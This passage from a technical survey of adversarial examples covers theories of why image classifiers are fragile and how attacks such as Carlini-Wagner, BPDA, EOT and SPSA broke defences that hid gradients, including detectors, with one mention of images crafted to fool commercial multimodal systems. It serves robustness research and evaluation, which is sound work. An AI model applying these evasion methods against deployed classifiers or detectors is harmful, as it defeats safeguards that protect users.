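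The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace trained a network only on unperturbed pictures that another network had misclassified, using that network's wrong labels. The new network also did better than chance on the test set. Training on a network's mistakes can evidently transfer much of what it has learned, so success in the relabelling experiment does not prove that the pictures contain a separate set of fragile features.

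*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, each from a different type of scan or microscope, at a budget of 4/255. New networks trained on the relabelled pictures scored well above chance on all five sets. For example, they classified tissue samples with 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%, and detected pneumonia with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These figures average the accuracy over classes, because some classes are much more common than others.

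For comparison, they also trained networks adversarially to discourage the use of fragile features. This lowered accuracy on the tissue samples from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on versions altered by blur, noise and similar corruptions. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the ordinary networks and those trained on relabelled pictures kept at most 0.04% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%.

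These results match the theory's prediction that a network that stops using fragile features has a higher clean error, but one that grows more slowly with perturbation size. The theory does not predict the budget at which a feature reverses, so it cannot explain why the error curve is steep near 1/255 and not, say, 20/255. Mouton and colleagues used only small images and the same network design for both stages of the relabelling, so the new network may have learned to copy the first one's behaviour, as Wallace's reply suggests.

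### Interference between features in superposition

Networks may also create the weakness through the way they store information. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 100 values has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions. To store more features, the network has to let their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, then reading out feature j gives

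aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

Each active feature that overlaps with a target feature slightly changes the target's reading. The sum of these changes, called interference, stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly and choose the direction of each change so that all the interference adds up. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. This is the linear argument applied to internal features instead of pixels.

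*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested the idea on small networks with a controlled amount of overlap. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to compress this information through a narrow layer before classifying the input. Because the researchers knew the exact rule, they could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

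For this network, the best Euclidean perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps the input to the narrow layer and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions in that layer that the network uses to identify the two classes. PGD found perturbations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical direction). When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. At a fixed width, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy.

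Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the logits of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted these shifts on CIFAR-10, using attacks of size 2/255.

| Width of the layer | Correlation between overlaps and side effects | Clean accuracy |
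|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The correlation shows how interference shapes an attack, but not how large a perturbation the attack needs. It is also weakest for the widest layer, which is most like an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary networks usually have far more than ten values before the output and still almost always fail, so overlap between class directions is probably not their main weakness, though interference in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of fragility.

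Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a stronger case that superposition is a major cause, and possibly the main one. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 values and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks stored more of them, and an attack generally caused a larger reconstruction error. The exception was when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, which made them less fragile. The influence also ran the other way, as adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored.

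Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few active features, on several versions of ResNet-18. The more robust the version, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its values, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM examples activated hardly any more than clean images did. The reconstruction evidence is indirect, since adversarial training may simplify a network's internal values in ways unrelated to superposition.

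Superposition should make logits change more for a perturbation of a given size, so that a smaller perturbation is enough to close a given logit gap. The error curve should therefore become steeper as more features share the same dimensions. Neither study predicts how steep it should be for a standard image classifier.

### The spread of a network's perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including ones that no person would recognise. They call the set of inputs to which a network gives a class more than 90% probability its perceptual manifold for that class. They sampled it as follows:

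1. Start from an image of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient to raise the probability of the chosen class.
3. Move any value outside the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat until the probability exceeds 90%, then keep the image.

They estimated the set's dimension from up to a million such images, using the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction of the data. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural pictures of one class, it was about 10, and a second method based on distances between neighbouring pictures gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio for an undefended ResNet-50 was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with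 about 20 for natural pictures.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction must pass close to every picture. To make the argument precise, they modelled the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the point differs from that of the centre by 1/6 in average squared size. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, the full difference remains. In the other d directions, the point has to travel only if it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

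In the simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 still corresponds to a typical change of 33 brightness levels per pixel value. A perturbation of 1.2 levels, enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network on half the pictures, has a squared length of 0.07. The ellipsoid model therefore predicts that a higher-dimensional set lies closer, but it does not explain most of the closeness.

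Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks generally had a lower participation ratio, down to about 250. Their sets also lay further from natural pictures and from random noise, with the average squared distance from noise rising from nearly zero to about 600. In the most robust networks, some samples from the sets with the lowest ratios looked like horses, dogs or deer, while almost all other samples looked like noise.

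These correlations do not show that a high participation ratio makes a network fragile, because the distance to the decision boundary could explain both the ratio and the robust accuracy. The sampling starts from noise, which spreads almost evenly over all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a short step is enough, the sampled images remain almost as varied as the noise, and the ratio stays close to 3,072. If adversarial training pushes the boundary away, the images have to change more and take on more of the class's structure, which lowers the ratio.

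Calling the participation ratio a "dimension" can also mislead, because it measures how evenly the samples spread, which can vary a great deal between sets of the same dimension. A standard network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so a picture inside the set can usually move a little in every direction without leaving it. The set then has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, whether the network is robust or fragile.

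One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy even though the ratios for its ten classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, which weakens the claim that robustness requires a low ratio. Salvatore and colleagues compared the networks at only one perturbation size, so their data cannot show whether the ratio predicts the shape of the error curve.

### Compatibility and experiments that could separate the theories

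Several of these explanations could be true of the same network. The half-space formula describes how far away the boundary is, and non-robust features would explain why training puts it there. Superposition would explain how the network's internal structure turns small changes to many features into a large change in the answer. Together, these could produce a perceptual manifold that spreads in nearly every direction.

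Researchers mainly disagree about whether fragility is a property of a feature in the picture or of the way a network represents it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis accept the relabelling result but explain it through superposition. In their account, the attack activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, so the perturbed pictures still contain something worth learning. The success of the relabelling experiment therefore doesn't show which theory is correct.

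A better test would be to train networks on the same pictures with different amounts of superposition but equal clean accuracy, then compare their error curves. If the curves were the same, superposition would not be the main cause. If removing superposition shifted the curve far to the right without any loss of accuracy, the pictures alone could not be the cause. This experiment requires a way to control superposition in full-size networks.

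Researchers could test Salvatore and colleagues' idea by training a network to have a low participation ratio without showing it any adversarial images. If its robust accuracy rose under strong attacks, that would be evidence that the ratio itself affects robustness. They could also sample the sets from several kinds of starting image to find out how much of the ratio comes from starting with noise.

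Researchers can test the noise account on any network by comparing the curve predicted from noise errors with the one measured by attacks. A network that handled strong noise almost perfectly but still failed under tiny perturbations would be evidence against it. Adversarial training has already shown that undefended networks are far from the geometric limits. Those limits would start to matter if every further gain in robustness required a lower clean error, but so far adversarial training has usually made networks more robust while raising their clean error.

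## Defences that hid the gradient, 2015 to 2018, and the attacks that broke them

A defence can lower a network's measured error by moving the decision boundary away from the pictures, or by making the attack fail without moving the boundary. Many defences researchers proposed between 2015 and 2018 mainly did the second. Other researchers then built attacks that got past them, often within a year, and the measured error rose again, in most cases to nearly 100%.

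### How masking changes the measured curve

PGD and most other attacks follow a gradient. Under gradient masking, that gradient is zero, random or misleading, so the attack can miss an adversarial example and the tester then counts the picture as robust. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues named the problem in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Masking does not change any picture's minimum adversarial distance, so the true error curve stays the same.

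Masking is easy to produce on purpose. Suppose someone changed Dong and colleagues' undefended ResNet-56 to report only its chosen class, with a probability of exactly 1, instead of a probability for every class. A small change to the pixels would almost never change that output, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to follow. The measured accuracy at 8/255 would rise from zero to nearly the clean accuracy of 92.6%, although the network would still give every picture the same label as before.

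Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. For classification errors, a network's obscurity to an attack is

obscurity = true robust error − robust error measured with that attack.

Any stronger attack gives a minimum for a defence's obscurity to a weak attack. If the error is 25% under the weak attack and 90% under the stronger one, that obscurity is at least 65 percentage points.

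### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported one of the largest apparent gains of the period. Engineers had used distillation to train a small network on the probabilities computed by a large one. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size and changed the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the logits z into probabilities:

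pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zₗ/T), summed over all classes l.

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it computes for each training picture at that temperature.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
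4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a single label. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected that training the second network on these probabilities would stop it from fitting the training pictures too tightly, and so make it less sensitive to small changes.

They tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount, so their results do not measure robustness under a max-norm budget. The attack could change up to 112 values in each picture, and they used it to try to make the network misclassify each of 100 pictures as each of the nine wrong classes.

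| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 points at every temperature. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also resisted FGSM.

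The temperature was acting on the attack's gradients, so the steady fall in attack success is weaker evidence than it looks. Papernot and colleagues had shown that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T makes the probabilities change more slowly with the pixels. They expected the network to keep this low sensitivity once T returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis. The logits do not stay fixed, because training makes them larger to compensate for the division by T.

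If the logits of two classes differ by 2, the odds between them at temperature T = 1 are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. At T = 100, the same odds require a gap of 200. When the defender sets T back to 1, that gap gives odds of about 10⁸⁷ to 1. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the losing class gets a probability of exactly 0 and the winner exactly 1.

The gradient then disappears, as it did when PGD failed on Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. At T = 1, a probability changes with a pixel value x at the rate

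∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ(∂zᵢ/∂x − Σ pₗ ∂zₗ/∂x).

For a losing class, the factor pᵢ is 0. For the winning class, the sum in the bracket reduces to that class's own term, so the bracket is 0. Papernot and colleagues had measured this vanishing gradient and taken it as a sign of robustness. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

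The same remedy, dividing all the logits by 100, restores the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits this way and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network assign 96.4% of MNIST pictures to a chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

An attacker can also use gradients from another network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained an undistilled substitute to copy a distilled network's outputs. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network, but examples made on the substitute succeeded at distillation temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. They found the same pattern in networks trained on small FGSM perturbations. Gradients from other networks still work against systems whose networks are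 kept entirely secret. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on public CLIP models and produced pictures that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial systems misread.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed an attack that avoids the softmax altogether. To turn a picture x into a chosen class t, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

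‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − z_t(x′), −κ).

The term ‖δ‖₂² is the squared Euclidean size of the perturbation. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest of the other logits. With κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as the two are equal, and the attack then works only to shrink the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack keeps raising the target's logit relative to the others until it exceeds the largest of them by κ.

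The constant c balances the two goals. If it is too small, the attack leaves the picture almost unchanged, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by repeated trials. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can be any number.

Using logits matters even for ordinary networks. Along a straight line from a picture to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. The gradient of a loss based on probabilities was typically about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and ½ near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. Distillation makes this problem worse, but it hardly affects an attack on the logits, because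 if the logits are 100 times larger, a value of c 100 times smaller cancels the difference.

Gradient descent on the max-norm reduces only the largest change to a pixel value and lets another grow in its place. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time the attack keeps all the changes below it.

On distilled networks with T = 100, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached its target class on every picture, whether perturbation size was measured by the max-norm, the Euclidean norm or the number of changed pixels. For a randomly chosen target, the average max-norm perturbation on MNIST was 46/255 for the distilled network and 41/255 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 5.9/255 for the distilled network and 3.3/255 for the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. The CIFAR-10 figures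 suggest a modest shift of the true error curve, but part of it may come from the attack being less efficient on the distilled network, whose average is still below the customary 8/255.

They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as before. With the new attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

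In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the defence with adversarial examples from an undefended network or with the new optimisation attacks, and that the optimisation attacks worked because of gradient masking. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class. A first network classifies each training picture several times with some of its units randomly switched off. The more its logits vary across these runs, the more probability the picture's new label gives to the outlier class.

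Papernot and McDaniel tested this version only on MNIST, where clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. It withstood many small perturbations, and attacks from substitute networks did about as well as attacks computed directly on the defended network, as expected if the defence was not masking gradients. Some settings of the Carlini and Wagner attack still evaded it, and Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

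### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. The attacker then needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded them all. Six did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them.

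Several detectors were themselves neural networks. One learned to separate ordinary MNIST digits from altered ones and caught 98% of the Carlini and Wagner examples when the attacker did not know about it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit was

(D + 1)·max{z₁, …, z_N}.

Here D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector finds a picture suspicious. Assuming the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class ranks first when D is positive but not when it is negative. The ordinary attack, aimed at one of the original classes, therefore had to fool the classifier and the detector at once. It always succeeded, with perturbations about 10% larger than on the unprotected classifier.

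Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to detect adversarial pictures with principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the data by how much the pictures vary along them. They found that adversarial MNIST digits differed from ordinary ones in the lowest-ranked directions. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the pictures, where almost all the pixels in ordinary digits are black and the standard attack had slightly brightened some of them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border. On MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by not changing pictures along the lowest-ranked directions.

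The hardest detector to evade used randomness. Feinman and colleagues ran a network many times on each picture, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and flagged the picture if the output varied too much. This caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class method, but the detector still caught 60% of their examples because it computed its score from probabilities instead of logits, which again left no suitable value of c.

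They then fixed several random versions of the network and looked for one perturbation that fooled all of them, by adding up the function f for each version. This worked on 98% of pictures. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be five times as large as for the unprotected network, averaging 1.1 in Euclidean size, or about five brightness levels per pixel value. People still could not see them, but Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. A failed adaptive attack can easily be mistaken for robustness, since a researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a detector that still caught most attacks.

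### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

By 2018, iterative attacks had become the normal test, and new defences appeared to survive them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They described three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a technique for attacking each.

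**Shattered gradients.** A defence can include an operation that has no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, and a rounded number stays constant until it suddenly jumps. Suppose the defence first cleans a picture with a function g and then classifies it with a network f. Since cleaning is supposed to change the picture very little, g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

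gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the cleaned picture g(x).

The attacker still runs the real g to compute the network's answer, and uses the stand-in only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If g does not resemble the identity, any smooth function close to g can serve as the stand-in. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in to compute the answer as well, the attack was much weaker or failed completely.

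Athalye and colleagues used this technique against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the network's near-linear response, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the attack replaced the jump with a gradual slope when computing gradients. Accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 fell from the claimed 50% to 0%.

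**Stochastic gradients.** Other defences make random changes to the picture or the network on every run. A gradient from one run may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead aim to fool the defence on average, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is a random change and E is the average over all such changes. In practice, the attacker averages over a sample at each step. This is called Expectation over Transformation.

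One ImageNet defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors tested it with attacks on a small fixed set of these and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step of their attack, so they did not need to try them all. They reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

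**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** Some defences clean a picture through a long series of steps, each using the result of the one before. The gradient through the whole series is a product of many factors. If each of 200 steps multiplies it by 0.9, less than a billionth remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 200-million-fold. The attacker can avoid this through reparameterisation, which means finding a function h whose output x = h(z) is always a picture that the cleaning leaves unchanged. The attacker can then search over z and ignore the cleaning step.

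Defense-GAN cleans an MNIST digit by replacing it with the closest one that a generative model G can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched for inputs z for which G(z) was close to the original digit but had the wrong label. They always found one, and these digits were on average only 1.46 times as far from the originals as those that fool an undefended network. Perfect cleaning would have left them unchanged, since G can already produce them, but the real defence cleans only approximately and moved them enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then treated the cleaning step as the identity when computing gradients, and this attack succeeded on 45% of digits.

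### What the nine defences kept

The table compares the accuracy that the inventors reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues left.

| Defence | Pictures and budget | Type of gradient | Claimed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shattered | No accuracy claim | 5% |
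| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet, Euclidean | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Stochastic | One-step test only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, Euclidean | Vanishing | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
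| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Usable | 50% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Usable | 16% | 15% |

The claimed and remaining figures do not always come from the same kind of test. The 32.8% for random resizing, for example, counts only pictures that the network initially classified correctly. For the detector, Athalye and colleagues also report an accuracy of 2% at about 4/255. Since error cannot fall as the budget grows, the detector's accuracy at 8/255 is at most 2%, not 5%.

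Adversarial training with PGD was the main defence that the attacks did not break, and it provided the robustness that some combined defences still had. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The combined network did worse because it had trained only on examples from a weak attack designed for the encoding. PixelDefend also added no robustness to an adversarially trained network. Cascade adversarial training kept almost all its claimed accuracy because its inventors had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed only a low accuracy.

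Defense-GAN is harder to judge. Its 55% may partly reflect the difficulty of attacking an imprecise cleaning step, since digits that would fool a perfect version of that step do exist. The attack in the Defense-GAN paper had failed on most digits even with no limit on perturbation size, which is a clear sign that the attack was faulty.

Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown a similar sign in its original paper. The paper's white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for another network left only 67%. A white-box attacker can use those examples too, so the true accuracy under white-box attack could not have been above 67%.

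Some of the inventors replied that the study had tested their work under the wrong assumptions. Those who proposed input transformations said their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it replaced small patches of a picture with patches from clean ones. This is a narrower claim than white-box robustness. The inventors of the detector said they had never intended it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues agreed but tested it anyway, because others might use it as one. They did not need to attack the detector itself, because it accepted 97% of the examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, compared with 98% of ordinary pictures.

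### Attacks that need no gradient

Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, reached similar conclusions at almost the same time with a more general tool. Instead of repairing each defence's gradient, they estimated a gradient from the network's outputs. Their method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), dates from 1992. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction v by setting every entry to +1 or −1.
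2. Measure the loss L after moving the picture a small distance s along v, and again after moving it the same distance the opposite way.
3. Compute [L(x + sv) − L(x − sv)] / (2s), and multiply it by v.
4. Average the results over many random directions, take a step along the average, and return to the allowed region.

If the loss is linear with gradient g, the third line gives (g·v)v. Each entry of this vector is the matching entry of g plus terms from the other pixels, which have random signs and cancel in the average. SPSA therefore recovers the gradient when there is one. It also works across the small jumps that rounding creates, because it compares two points a measurable distance apart, whereas an exact derivative only describes an infinitely small neighbourhood. However, SPSA is orders of magnitude slower than PGD.

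| Defence | Pictures and budget | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Averaged gradients |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |
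| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% | None better than PGD |

Two quite different attacks left PixelDefend with almost the same accuracy, 10% with SPSA and 9% with Athalye and colleagues' stand-in gradient, which is good evidence that the defence itself was weak. Uesato and colleagues used a faster version of the defence, so the exact figures may differ for the original.

The denoiser is an ordinary neural network that cleans a picture before classification, so its gradient was never hidden. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers could not see it. Its inventors' white-box test used examples made for the classifier without the denoiser, and these barely reduced accuracy. Uesato and colleagues instead ran PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. The competition result still shows that the denoiser can help against attackers who do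 not know about it.

They also tested the claim behind PixelDefend that a generative model of natural pictures assigns low probability to adversarial examples. A threshold on the model's score caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while rejecting only 1% of clean pictures. When they added the score to the attack's objective, the same threshold caught none, and the altered pictures scored as more probable than the originals.

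Adversarial training was the only defence in which the researchers had not expected to find masking. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA fooled it on only 0.2% of pictures where PGD had failed. Later researchers adopted SPSA as a check on new defences. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), the strongest network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and the two attacks ended at similar losses on most pictures. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should often have done better than PGD. This agreement falls short of proof, because both attacks search by small steps from nearby points and could miss the same distant error.

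## Standard tests of robustness and the defences broken since 2019

Athalye and colleagues had to design a separate attack for almost every defence they broke. Since 2019, researchers have tried to catch faulty tests earlier, using lists of warning signs and fixed sets of attacks that anyone can run. Both have exposed many weak defences, though some were still broken only by attacks designed by hand.

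### Checks on a measured curve

A faulty attack often produces an error curve that no network could have. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget for every new defence and checking four things:

1. A larger budget never lowers the attack's success rate.
2. The attack succeeds on every picture at some budget. With no limit at all, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class.
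3. Iterative attacks do better than single-step attacks.
4. Attacks that use the gradient do better than attacks that don't, because they have more information.

If a curve fails one of these checks, the attack needs repair, and the measured accuracy is probably too high.

The attack behind each point on the curve should also run long enough that doubling the number of steps finds no more errors. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, gradient attacks that move one level per step usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but against one defence they needed a million. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per picture. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations on each picture, because any error that random search finds and the main attack misses is a sign of a fault in the main attack.

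A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results picture by picture. Suppose a network is tested on five pictures, and one attack fools it on pictures 1 and 2 and another on pictures 2 and 3. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the network on three pictures, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every check on the list, and that some of the strongest defences, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all.

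### An impossible curve from a ballot reader

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found such a curve for undefended networks. The networks decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot, using greyscale images of 40×50 pixels. For each network, they chose 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly, and attacked them with an improved version of PGD. They ran the attack once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with a loss based on the difference between the two logits. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

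| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the cross-entropy loss, VGG-16 seems to recover at a budget of 255/255, which fails the first check. A budget that large even lets the attacker turn a blank bubble into a filled one.

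The cause was rounding, as it was for defensive distillation. For one picture, ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The less likely class should then get a probability of about 3×10⁻⁴³, which is below the range that 32-bit numbers store at full precision. The software rounded it to zero, which made the gradient zero too. A similar picture with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 did not cause this problem. Engineers can therefore mask a gradient unintentionally, just by training a network on an easy task until it is extremely confident.

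VGG-16 failed the check only at the largest budget, which rounding alone does not explain. The attack's first step is twice the budget, so at 255/255 it turns every pixel with a non-zero gradient pure black or white. The attack may then have reached an image where the gradient was zero and stayed there.

A test at only one perturbation budget could have missed the fault in the cross-entropy attack. Mahmood and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on only clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles. At 8/255, the network kept 100% accuracy under attacks using either loss. At 255/255, its accuracy was still 100% under the cross-entropy attack but fell to 0% under the attack using the other loss.

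### Comparing defences by whole curves

Dong and colleagues used full curves to compare 16 networks, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, under 15 attacks. For attacks with a fixed budget, they found the budget at which a network began to misclassify each picture by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets.

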